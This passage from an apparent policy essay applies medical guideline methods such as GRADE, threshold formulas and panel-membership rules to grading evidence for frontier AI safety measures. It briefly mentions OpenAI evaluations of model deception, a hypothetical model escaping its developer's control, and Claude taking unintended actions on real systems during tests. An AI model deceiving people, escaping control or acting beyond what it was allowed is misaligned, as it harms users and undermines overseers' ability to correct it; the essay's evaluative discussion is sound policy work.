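Clinical trials deal with a related problem by blinding patients, so that they don't know which treatment they are getting. The nearest equivalent for AI is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work. OpenAI does this in one evaluation by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and having a model write a new final reply. That would be a better surrogate than a story about blackmail, perhaps closer to bone density than to blood phosphate. But OpenAI chose conversations likely to provoke deception,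 so the result would not be the rate of deception across all users. Replaying a conversation is also harder when the model has been acting on live websites.

### What a randomized trial changes

AI research includes randomized trials when the subjects are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of these participants, 77 had help from AI models and 76 had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

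The rating clearly starts at high certainty because participants were randomly assigned to get AI help or not. The outcome, whether people completed the laboratory work, is also more convincing than a model's choice in a story. But the evidence loses a level for imprecision, because the interval includes both a 26% reduction in success and an increase of more than two and a half times. It loses at least one more level for indirectness, bringing it to low certainty at best, because the models date from mid-2025 and volunteers differ from people who want to do harm.

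A company could easily misuse such a trial by announcing that AI had made no significant difference. A panel using GRADE would have to write that AI may have little effect on success, or may increase it considerably, and that newer models might do more. Randomization shows what caused a difference between two groups, but a small trial still gives an imprecise estimate, and results from an old model may not apply to current ones.

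### Do reviewers agree, and do the grades hold up?

If two panels can rate the same experiment two levels apart, it matters how well GRADE's users agree on more familiar material. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013), Mustafa and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Agreement between pairs of students rose from 0.31 by impression to 0.66 with GRADE, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of GRADE working group members rose from 0.27 to 0.72. These are large improvements, but all the raters had done training exercises first, and people who develop GRADE helped run the study.

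Reviewers agree less on some of the judgments that go into a grade. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials, and that teams often misuse the first version of ROBINS-I, a similar tool for other studies. Reviewers also have to decide how many flaws make a study unreliable. Three teams that Guyatt and colleagues cite set the number at one, two and three. No experiment is likely to show which team was right, because that depends on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and Guyatt and colleagues write that we "do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

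Even teams that use numerical limits set them differently. *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* lowered a rating if a standard measure of disagreement between studies reached 25%, and again if a comparison had fewer than 800 participants. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution*, a review of muscle activity studies, set these limits at 75% and 300. Evidence from 500 people with 50% disagreement would lose two levels under the first rules and could lose none under the second.

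Gartlehner and colleagues found that evidence grades were poor predictors of which findings would last. Their study, *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016), used a version of GRADE from a US research program. They took medical findings that had ended up with high-certainty evidence and prepared 160 sets of documents that varied in the amount and quality of evidence. Professional reviewers graded each set without seeing the final estimate. The researchers then checked whether the estimate in each set matched the final one.

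Findings with high grades held up less often than people expected, and findings with low grades held up more often. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 at predicting which findings would hold up, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Readers can still use a low grade to see what is missing from the evidence, but a panel should not present "very low certainty" as a forecast that a rule will prove wrong.

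AI researchers could run both kinds of study faster than doctors can. To measure agreement, they could give the same 20 or 30 safety experiments to several teams with no ties to the developers. The teams would agree only on the questions, then grade the experiments separately. If they mostly disagreed about one issue, such as whether training identical copies counts as randomization, a written rule might solve the problem. If they disagreed about how well responses to fictional dilemmas reflect real behavior, better instructions would not help much until someone collected evidence on that point.

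Researchers could test whether the grades predict anything by recording them before anyone repeats the experiments. Other companies would then try the same training on their own models, the kind of replication Kutasov and colleagues call for, and measure the results with replayed conversations and incident rates as well as stories. They could start with the methods Chen and colleagues collected for ten different failures, because training a model with one of them takes about 30 minutes on a single chip. If findings with higher grades were replicated on new models clearly more often than the rest, companies and regulators would have good reason to rely on the grades. If the grades did no better than 0.58, they would still be a useful record of a panel's reasoning, but a poor guide to which safety measures will work on the next model.

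## Making recommendations when evidence is thin or soon out of date

A panel that graded the evidence for AI safety measures would probably rate most of it low or very low. Medical panels often make recommendations with evidence no better than this. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 American medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. Strong evidence supported 10% of them, moderate evidence 22%, and weak or very weak evidence 32%. For the remaining 36%, the societies had no evidence or had not rated it.

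The societies still classed 2,303 of these recommendations as strong, and 73% of the strong ones had evidence weaker than "strong". That figure overstates the problem because it includes recommendations based on moderate evidence, which GRADE allows panels to make strong. But about 40% of the strong recommendations had weak evidence, very weak evidence or no rated evidence. For example, American cardiologists strongly recommended using drugs to control blood pressure in one common form of heart failure, although the evidence came from people with ordinary high blood pressure. An AI panel would be using similarly indirect evidence if it based recommendations for new models on studies of last year's models.

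Medical societies that used GRADE unchanged did best at matching the strength of their recommendations to the evidence. They scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.60 for societies with their own systems and 0.33 for those that had modified GRADE. Only three societies had modified it, so their specialties may explain part of the difference. The low score is still a warning for AI safety frameworks, because cybersecurity reviewers have already dropped some of GRADE's criteria. In a 2026 editorial, *Striving for High-Quality Clinical Guidelines*, the *United European Gastroenterology Journal* announced that it would no longer publish guidelines that use GRADE in name only.

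### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE calls a strong recommendation discordant if it rests on low or very low certainty evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines were discordant, including 18 with no studies behind them. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, such as life-threatening bleeding during surgery, in which trials are hard to run.

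Not all of these discordant recommendations were mistakes, because GRADE recognizes five situations that can justify one. Chong and colleagues judged that about seven in ten of the 78 recommendations with some evidence fitted one of these situations, but they had to guess at the panels' reasons because the panels had never cited any of the five. Most of the recommendations that fitted none were about local procedures, such as which organization should be responsible for a task.

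Panels can make recommendations from thin evidence without overstating their case. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, studied 45 guidelines from the GRADE Working Group or its two chairs. About 81% of the rated recommendations had low or very low certainty evidence, and fewer than 2% had high certainty evidence. The panels made nearly four-fifths of their recommendations conditional. They also made 104 discordant recommendations, which are strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence, and 91 of these fitted an exception that GRADE allows. In a comparison group of guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine, where the evidence ratings were slightly better, only 19 of 504 discordant recommendations fitted an exception.

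Panels have a reason to make recommendations stronger than the evidence supports. Chong and colleagues cite research in which guideline developers worried that people would ignore conditional recommendations. The worry had some basis, because countries adopt the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. An AI panel would feel the same pressure if it expected companies to treat conditional recommendations as optional.

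The table gives a medical example of each exception. The examples come from the GRADE handbook, a MAGICapp help page for guideline writers (*When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*), and *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021).

| Situation | What the panel knew | Strong recommendation |
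|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, possible benefit | Avian influenza often kills and had no effective alternative treatment. Studies of seasonal influenza suggested that the antiviral oseltamivir might help | Give oseltamivir |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | For cataract surgery, an anesthetic injection behind the eye may have some advantages over numbing the surface, but it can cause bleeding and even life-threatening complications | Do not use the injection |
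| Benefits that seem equal, one option clearly less harmful | For an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria, antibiotics seem to work as well as radiation or stomach surgery, and they do less harm | Use antibiotics |
| Benefits known to be equal, one option possibly more harmful | Several blood pressure drugs work equally well in pregnancy, but weak evidence suggests that ACE inhibitors cause more harm | Avoid ACE inhibitors |
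| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone helps men who lack it, but weak evidence suggests that it makes prostate cancer spread | Do not give it to men with prostate cancer |

The handbook's test for all five is whether the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. For instance, if antibiotics turned out to work less well than radiation, many patients could still have radiation afterwards.

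Some of these situations would carry over to AI quite easily. Suppose two ways of monitoring users seemed to catch about the same amount of misuse, but one required staff to read far fewer private conversations. A panel could strongly recommend the less intrusive one without knowing exactly how much misuse either caught.

The exception for life-threatening illness is easier to abuse, because someone could argue that advanced AI threatens everyone's life and that a panel should therefore strongly recommend any safeguard that might help. Doctors knew that avian influenza was deadly and were unsure only about the drug, whereas the danger from advanced AI is itself uncertain. MAGICapp's version of the exception also requires tolerable side effects and a cost that is small relative to the benefit. The exception would fit better after something had already gone wrong, for example if a model had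 escaped its developer's control and an untested method might stop it.

### Advising against the release of a model

The exception for catastrophic harm seems well suited to frontier AI, but no panel appears to have applied it to frontier AI yet. It seems rare even in medicine, since Chong and colleagues found no Irish recommendation that fitted it.

Its wording also varies between sources. The GRADE handbook describes good evidence of *modest* benefits alongside weak evidence of a possible catastrophe. MAGICapp's table, which GRADE co-founder Gordon Guyatt supplied, allows for benefits of any size. Developers would say their models have more than modest benefits, so an AI panel would probably need MAGICapp's version and would have to weigh large benefits against a much larger possible harm.

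Doctors have a formula for decisions of this kind. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treating a patient is better than not treating. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain, *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If *p* is the probability of disease, treatment is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. That is the case when

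*p* > 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

In the AI case, the treatment is holding back a model, and the disease is the model being one that would cause a catastrophe. Holding back a dangerous model prevents the catastrophe, so *B* is the size of that harm. Holding back a safe model loses the benefit of releasing it, so *H* is that benefit. The threshold is therefore the benefit divided by the sum of benefit and harm, which is very close to benefit divided by harm when the harm is much larger.

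Suppose releasing a model would save 1,000 lives over the following year by speeding up medical research. This number and those in the table are invented.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Advise against release if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.001% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |

A panel could reasonably hope to decide on the evidence in the first row, but not in the last two, where no realistic amount of testing would show that the risk was low enough. Under the statistical rule for trials without a failure, a panel would need about 300,000 flawless trials to be 95% confident that a risk was below 0.001%, and about 24 million to be equally confident that it was below 1 in 8 million. Those figures also assume that each trial fairly tests whether a catastrophe would happen, and no laboratory can arrange such a trial. Expert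 judgment would not help either. The forecaster in Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, who never gives a probability below 1%, would advise against release in every row but the first.

A large enough harm therefore makes the panel advise against almost every release, including releases of harmless models. The evidence then no longer affects the recommendation, and there is little reason to have a guideline panel. The same reasoning can also count against withholding a model. If there is a tiny chance that the model would find a treatment in time to stop a terrible pandemic, withholding it could be catastrophic too, and the panel would have to compare two minute probabilities that nobody knows.

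One sensible limit is to require some evidence of the catastrophe, even if its certainty is low. The warning about testosterone, for example, came from what doctors had seen or measured in patients. For AI, a trial in which a model helped novices with dangerous laboratory work would count, as would a real incident in which safeguards failed. A coherent story about how a model might end the world would not be enough by itself.

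The panel should also ask how much of the risk its advice would remove. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a fuller formula that divides the threshold by the treatment's effectiveness. If a rival is about to release a similar model, holding back a developer's own model might remove only a tenth of the risk, which would raise the threshold for a catastrophe with a million deaths from 0.1% to 1%. This adjustment is legitimate, but every developer can use it as an excuse by pointing to the others. A panel that writes for the whole industry is in a better position because it can advise all developers to hold back at once.

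The choice is also rarely between releasing a model and withholding it permanently. A company could keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website. Suppose this saved 950 lives instead of 1,000 and halved the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. A panel could then advise against publishing the weights if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.01%, a tenth of the probability that would justify advising against any release. If the model turned out to be harmless, this advice would have saved 50 fewer lives than publishing the weights, rather than the 1,000 fewer that would result from withholding the model.

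### How a model differs from a drug

Doctors can put real numbers into these formulas. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may be deciding whether to stay on a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding. If the drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots (again invented figures), and the patient minded both outcomes equally, treatment would be worthwhile when the risk of a new clot was above 2% divided by 0.8, or 2.5%. Researchers can measure each of these rates by following patients. However, Djulbegovic and colleagues note that many guidelines classify a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3% risk as low, without making clear where those figures came from.

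Panel members cannot find a comparable rate for AI releases by counting past catastrophes. They can still use the arithmetic to see what they would have to believe to support a recommendation, and therefore where they disagree, but they cannot use it to determine whether the probability of a catastrophe is above or below 0.1%.

Frontier AI also lacks a comparison group. Researchers can compare men who took testosterone with similar men who did not, but they cannot observe the same year with and without a particular model. If a company holds a model back and no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the caution prevented one or was unnecessary. A strong recommendation can make this worse by discouraging the research that might correct it. Yao and colleagues warn that unjustified strong recommendations in medicine may constrain later trials.

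When a medical choice depends heavily on personal values, a panel using GRADE might decline to make a recommendation and leave the choice to patient and doctor. The GRADE handbook gives the example of a transplant for thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. The transplant may cure the patient but carries a 33% risk of early death. Leaving the choice to the patient is reasonable because the patient stands to benefit and can refuse. People who might die in an epidemic that an AI model helped start don't get to accept or refuse the risk. The handbook's advice for policymakers fits their situation better. It says that weak, or conditional, recommendations call for substantial debate with many stakeholders. An AI panel should therefore not treat a conditional recommendation as permission for each company to decide privately.

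Developers cannot recall downloaded weights the way a doctor can stop a treatment that is going badly. This makes a delay more attractive than either releasing the model now or never releasing it, because a delay keeps both options open. In the invented example, a three-month delay would lead to about 250 more deaths. If tests during those months could catch half of the dangerous models, the threshold for a delay would be 0.05% when a million lives are at stake, half the threshold for never releasing the model. But the panel would have to specify which test results would end the delay, or the same reasoning could justify extending it again and again.

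### When the panel is not sure enough

Most AI recommendations would not fall under any of the five exceptions, so under GRADE they would normally be conditional. The opening words can make this plain. Some American societies write "in the absence of reliable evidence, we recommend", and Qureshi and colleagues suggest that others could do the same.

A panel can also decline to make a recommendation. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, has a separate grade for insufficient evidence. But the Task Force recognizes that this grade leaves people without help. The GRADE handbook quotes its remark that decision makers "do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence". GRADE encourages panels to make a weak recommendation where they can, despite their discomfort, since doctors will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel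 has. A panel that makes no recommendation should explain whether the evidence was too poor, the benefits and harms too evenly balanced, or people's values too different.

In an AI safety framework, a statement that the evidence is insufficient would also need a sentence on what the developer should do in the meantime. When a doctor has no recommendation on a screening test, the patient usually carries on as before. But a developer with a finished model has to release it, restrict it or withhold it, and would probably treat the lack of a recommendation as permission to release it.

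Sometimes it is better to allow an intervention only in research. GRADE reserves this recommendation for cases in which the evidence is insufficient, further studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and those studies would be worth their cost. The panel should specify the questions and outcomes researchers need to study, and it may strongly recommend against any other use. An AI panel could similarly advise that only approved research teams use a model with a worrying new ability until they have answered certain questions about it. Research use can still cause harm, so the recommendation would also have to cover the conditions of the research. Some of Claude's unintended actions on real systems, for example, happened during Anthropic's own tests.

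Some advice is too obvious to grade, and GRADE calls it a good practice statement. According to *Good or best practice statements* (2022), the panel is typically very confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, but the supporting evidence is indirect. *GRADE Guidance* (Dewidar, Akl and colleagues, 2026) updated the rules because panels still found them hard to apply. A summary by IR Sant Pau, one of the research institutes involved, *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations*, lists three acceptable grounds: ethical principles and human rights, widely accepted essential practices, and strong and well-established scientific evidence. The panel should still consider harms, costs and people's values, and explain why it did not review the evidence formally.

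"Record which version of the model you tested" and "tell employees how to report a safety concern" would qualify as good practice statements, because nobody could sensibly recommend the opposite. "Test models for dangerous capabilities before release" would not qualify, although it sounds as obvious, because it leaves open which tests to use, how often to run them and how long to delay a release for them. Those choices involve trade-offs that a panel would need evidence to weigh. According to the summary from Sant Pau, medical guidelines have used good practice statements to make recommendations without explicitly assessing the evidence. The temptation to do this would be greater in AI, where nearly everything lacks good evidence.

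A single guideline can use several of these options. The Irish guideline on sepsis contained 71 graded recommendations and 18 ungraded statements of best practice, and its panel made no recommendation in four places. Readers can then see which advice rests on research and which on common sense. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* describes a similar approach, in which the panel made "practice points" by consensus where it lacked the data to combine studies.

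### What experts can contribute

Where studies are missing, panels usually turn to expert opinion, as the AI standards bodies do now. Yao and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing recommendations that panels had labeled "consensus based" with ones labeled "evidence based", looking only at those with low-quality evidence. In American cardiology guidelines, 56% of the consensus recommendations were strong without fitting any of GRADE's exceptions for making strong recommendations on such evidence, compared with 31% of the evidence-based ones. In cancer guidelines the figures were 25% and 9%.

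The overconfidence also mostly favored action. Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations in cardiology that rested on weak evidence, 113 were for doing something and only two were against. An AI panel that worked in the same way might keep adding safeguards and seldom remove one that did not help. Every guideline panel has to interpret evidence and reach agreement, so Yao and colleagues suspect that the label "consensus" lets panels be less disciplined.

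Structured methods for collecting expert opinion can help, but they can't supply missing evidence. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so that the most senior person has less influence. The Irish panel on risk in pregnancy used a version of this method after finding no suitable guideline to adapt. Most of the 18 strong recommendations made without any studies came from the panel's guideline.

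It is better to ask experts what they have observed before asking what they advise. An AI panel could send the same form to every professional team that tries to break safeguards. Each team would report how many models it had attacked, how long each attempt took, how often attempts succeeded and who had checked the results. These uncontrolled observations would still get a low grade, but the panel could see how many cases each opinion was based on and notice when two experts were describing the same case.

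Confidentiality would be a serious obstacle to grading evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more openness than many expert panels offer. Outsiders still cannot grade the redacted evidence, so a guideline panel would need either the same access as METR or permission to mark such evidence down.

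### Keeping up with new models

A full medical guideline commonly takes two years or more to produce, and AI changes a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the reported rate, time horizons would double nearly seven times in two years, becoming about 100 times longer.

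A panel would have to grade this finding too. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safety rule had taken effect at 40 hours, nobody could have been sure whether it applied to that model.

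The trend is also indirect evidence about the abilities that worry safety researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But even if the abilities that worry safety researchers took twice as long to double as METR's horizons, they would still grow tenfold in two years.

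Medicine has two faster kinds of guideline. In a rapid guideline, a panel takes a narrow question and shortens the usual steps. The GRADE group has published advice on producing one in one to two weeks during an emergency, and at METR's rate, time horizons would grow by less than 10% in two weeks. In a living guideline, the panel stays together and revises individual recommendations as new evidence appears. The World Health Organization did this for COVID-19 drugs, and Qureshi and colleagues consider it a success. Rapid guidelines are much more common. Of the 45 GRADE guidelines that Gao and colleagues studied, 16 were rapid and one was living.

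Both methods shorten the time between a study and a recommendation, but not the time the study takes. The COVID-19 panel could revise its advice often because researchers around the world kept finishing trials. AI has few comparable trials, and their results go out of date quickly. If a study takes nine months, the newest models at the end will have time horizons nearly six times as long as those of the models it tested. To judge whether an older trial still applied, a living panel would therefore need prompt incident reports and quick tests it could repeat on each new model.

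AI agents could speed up searching and data extraction, but they seem less ready to make the judgments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding how well an experiment on an old model predicts a new one's behavior is closer to those tasks than to programming, so for now people would have to do it.

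Some recommendations would need less frequent review than others. Advice to report serious incidents might last for years because it does not depend on what the latest model can do, but advice that a particular safeguard is good enough could be wrong by the next release. A panel could give advice about specific safeguards an expiry date and require stricter protection after that date, so that a company would gain nothing from a late review.

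Companies also need some stability, because they cannot rebuild their security every month. A living panel could publish new ratings at any time but change its recommendations only after events it had named in advance, such as a model defeating a safeguard the panel had relied on. Anthropic already revises its policy often, so companies can cope with some change. Under a living guideline, each new version would also have to state which evidence had changed and how that evidence was now rated.

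## Who sits on the panel

A living panel would have to decide repeatedly whether new evidence justified a new rating. Two panels can rate the same AI experiments two levels apart, so the choice of members could determine what developers have to do. Medicine has rules on panel membership for this reason, and its worst disputes over guidelines have often been about who sat on the panel.

### What medicine requires

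The Institute of Medicine (2011) recommends that panels include clinicians, experts in method and people the guideline will affect. Eccles and colleagues cite five studies comparing single-discipline panels with mixed ones. In all five, the mixed panels made more conservative recommendations. The studies had no correct answer to check the recommendations against, so they don't show that the mixed panels were right. A panel also needs people from different professions to interpret the evidence when studies are scarce, and a profession that had no part in writing a guideline may not follow it.

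A methodologist is an expert in assessing evidence rather than in the disease. At WHO, the methodologist checks the GRADE ratings and helps the panel turn them into recommendations. Knowledge of the topic is useful for this role but not essential. *Drivers of the opioid crisis* (Spithoff, Leece and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which evidence reviews were less accurate when subject experts led them.

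Patients help a panel choose questions and outcomes that matter to them, but a panel that includes patients may still not listen to them. Eccles and colleagues describe a guideline program in the north of England that tried several approaches. Individual patients on panels rarely spoke and struggled with the technical language, and the panels did not act on their contributions. A patient advocate used to arguing with health professionals did better. Workshops also worked, because there was time to explain the methods, but they took a lot of resources. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence recommends at least two lay members and briefs them beforehand. *Community engagement in health guidelines and other normative products* (Bohren, Zahroh and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter standard in its review, excluding publications that reported only one or two community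 members on a panel.

Mixed panels have their own weakness because their members differ in status. A nurse or a patient may defer to a famous professor, and the group may then agree on something that several members privately doubt. WHO therefore expects the chair to draw out every view. The chair can offer a personal opinion but must not impose it.

WHO also requires a plan, made before the first meeting, for how the panel will reach decisions and what it will do if it cannot agree. WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* defines consensus as general agreement and allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. A panel that chooses its voting rule after a disagreement starts can pick the rule that produces the answer it prefers.

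### Opioid guidelines without addiction experts

A panel can include several disciplines and still leave out everyone likely to object. Spithoff and colleagues looked for this in 13 guidelines on prescribing opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. The guidelines, twelve American and one Canadian, came out between 2009 and 2012, when opioid prescribing was near its peak.

The researchers used a checklist called the Guideline Panel Review, which assigns a red flag for each of seven features that can introduce bias. Two reviewers assessed each guideline independently and discussed any disagreements. One feature is "panel stacking", or choosing members so that the recommendation on a controversial topic is decided in advance.

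Stacking is hard to detect from outside because reviewers seldom know what members believed before they joined. Spithoff and colleagues used expertise as a substitute. They reasoned that pain specialists would see the benefits of opioids and addiction specialists would see the harms, so a balanced panel needed at least 10% of each. They list six guidelines that failed this test, all because fewer than 10% of the members had expertise in addiction. (Their summary table counts seven.)

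The 13 guidelines received 43 red flags. Seven panels had no methodologist or gave the methodologist only a minor role. Twelve lacked patient representatives, members who were not doctors, or both. The one panel that had both, from the Institute for Clinical Systems Improvement, was also one of the six with too few addiction experts. A panel can therefore satisfy the rules on patients and disciplines without including enough of the people who know most about the harm.

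The study shows a risk of bias, but not that different members would have written different advice. The researchers chose the 10% limit themselves, and nobody had validated the checklist. They point out that whoever convenes a panel could do better by asking applicants to declare their views. An AI panel could easily do this, since many experts have already published their opinions on how dangerous advanced AI is.

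### The Lyme disease dispute

Deciding who deserves a seat is harder when the two sides disagree about whether there is a real scientific controversy. This happened with Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. Some patients still have fatigue, pain or trouble concentrating months after treatment. In 2006 a panel from the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) found no convincing biological evidence that the infection persists after standard treatment, and advised against more antibiotics for these symptoms. A rival group, the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), holds that the infection can persist and may need prolonged treatment. Insurers cited the IDSA guideline when they refused to pay for that treatment.

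In November 2006 Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, opened an antitrust investigation into how the IDSA had written its Lyme guideline. Johnson and Stricker (2010), in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, explain the legal theory, which Johnson helped to develop. When competitors agree on a standard, their decision replaces competition between them, so the process has to be fair and open. Both sat on the board of ILADS and say they are on the minority side.

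*Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2008) reported that the chairman of the IDSA's Lyme disease guideline panel was biased about chronic Lyme disease and had picked a like-minded panel without proper scrutiny. It also reported undisclosed financial interests, and that the IDSA had told scientists and doctors with other views that the panel was full, then enlarged it. An earlier panel, it reported, had removed a member who refused to join the consensus. The IDSA maintains that the allegations were unfounded, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Panel Upholds Lyme Disease Treatment Guidelines*.

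A settlement ended the investigation in April 2008 and left the guideline in effect while a new panel reviewed it, as *Lyme treatment accord ends antitrust probe* (2008) reported. Nobody from the 2006 panel could serve on the new one. The IDSA had to accept open applications, and both sides chose the medical ethicist Howard Brody as ombudsman to screen the applicants for conflicts of interest. The new panel had to hold a public hearing, and it could keep a recommendation only if at least 75% of its members voted for it.

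The Lyme disease review panel's eight members received submissions from about 150 people and organizations and heard 18 speakers, two of them patients (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010, *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel*). They upheld every recommendation, all unanimously except one that passed 7–1, and voted 8–0 that the guideline needed no changes. Controlled trials had found little benefit from prolonged antibiotics and some serious harms, such as bloodstream infections from intravenous lines. The members also read many reports of patients who had improved on long courses, but decided that such reports could suggest a hypothesis but not test it.

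Johnson and Stricker dispute the fairness of this second panel too. Brody excluded any doctor who earned more than $10,000 a year from treating Lyme disease. Doctors who treat it usually specialize in it, so Johnson and Stricker argue that this rule alone removed the dissenters. Most panelists were IDSA members, and the chair was a former president of the society.

Johnson and Stricker also object to how the panel handled a tie. The members split 4–4 on a sentence that required laboratory tests to confirm most forms of the disease. Under the 75% rule, a recommendation needed six of the eight votes. According to Johnson and Stricker, the panel first treated the tie as a reason to leave the sentence unchanged, then reclassified it as a statement rather than a recommendation after Blumenthal objected. The panel's report does list it separately, as a statement from the executive summary, and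 suggests that future authors make it clearer. The outcome depended on which rule applied to a tie.

The guideline's defenders reject the idea that there were two scientific camps to balance. Gary Wormser, who chaired the 2006 panel, co-wrote *Antiscience and ethical concerns associated with advocacy of Lyme disease* (Auwaerter, Bakken and colleagues, 2011), which cites four placebo-controlled trials of further antibiotic treatment. The two largest found no benefit, the other two found equivocal benefit at most, and none of the investigators thought the possible benefits outweighed the risks. European societies had independently given similar advice. The paper compares some Lyme activists to people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, and reports that activists have stalked and threatened scientists. If the paper is right about the evidence, an equal number of seats for each side would have given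 an unsupported theory the same standing as the trials.

The review is good evidence that the 2006 advice was sound, because eight people who had not written it reached the same conclusion from the trials. It is weaker evidence that the process was fair, because few dissenters could have passed the screening. The IDSA used a broader panel for its next guideline, which it wrote with two other medical societies. The IDSA reports that the 36 panelists included three patient representatives and a consumer representative, and that one of the four co-chairs was a methodologist. *Clinical Practice Guidelines by the Infectious Diseases Society of America* (Lantos, Rumbaugh and colleagues, 2020) still lists Wormser and Allen Steere, another member of the 2006 panel, as authors.

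An AI panel could rarely settle an argument this way, because it would seldom have evidence as strong as four placebo-controlled trials. Johnson and Stricker argue that bias on a panel does the most damage when the evidence is weak, since members fill the gaps with their own opinions. By their count, 38 of the 71 recommendations in the 2006 guideline rested on expert opinion. The share would probably be higher for an AI safety framework, so the choice of members would matter more.

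### Who writes the AI documents

Company employees write the frontier safety frameworks. At OpenAI, for example, leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about the company's models and advises on safeguards. Neither this group nor the two officers who propose changes at Anthropic would count as a panel under the rules for clinical guidelines, because they all work for the companies that have to follow the frameworks.

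The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote the drafts. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Some campaigners objected to this extra access, although the developers could only argue for changes and did not write the drafts themselves.

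Developers have a more direct role in European standards. Joint Technical Committee 21 of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing the standards that support the EU's AI Act, and its experts join through national standards organizations. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that of the 143 members it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Some of these companies presumably buy or test AI systems, so the 55% does not measure the influence of frontier developers alone. EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage consumer groups, unions and small businesses to take part, but the national organizations cast the formal votes.

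The International AI Safety Report reserves no seats for companies. Independent experts write the text and have full discretion over its content. Company staff were among the outside reviewers of the 2025 edition. The United Nations panel has the most explicit rules, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. The rules exclude UN employees but not company employees.

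These last two bodies have the most careful rules on balanced membership, but they review evidence, as a systematic review team does in medicine, and don't tell developers what to do. The people who turn evidence into requirements are mostly company staff, or members of committees where companies are well represented. None of the five arrangements appears to reserve a seat for a methodologist.

### Should developers' engineers vote?

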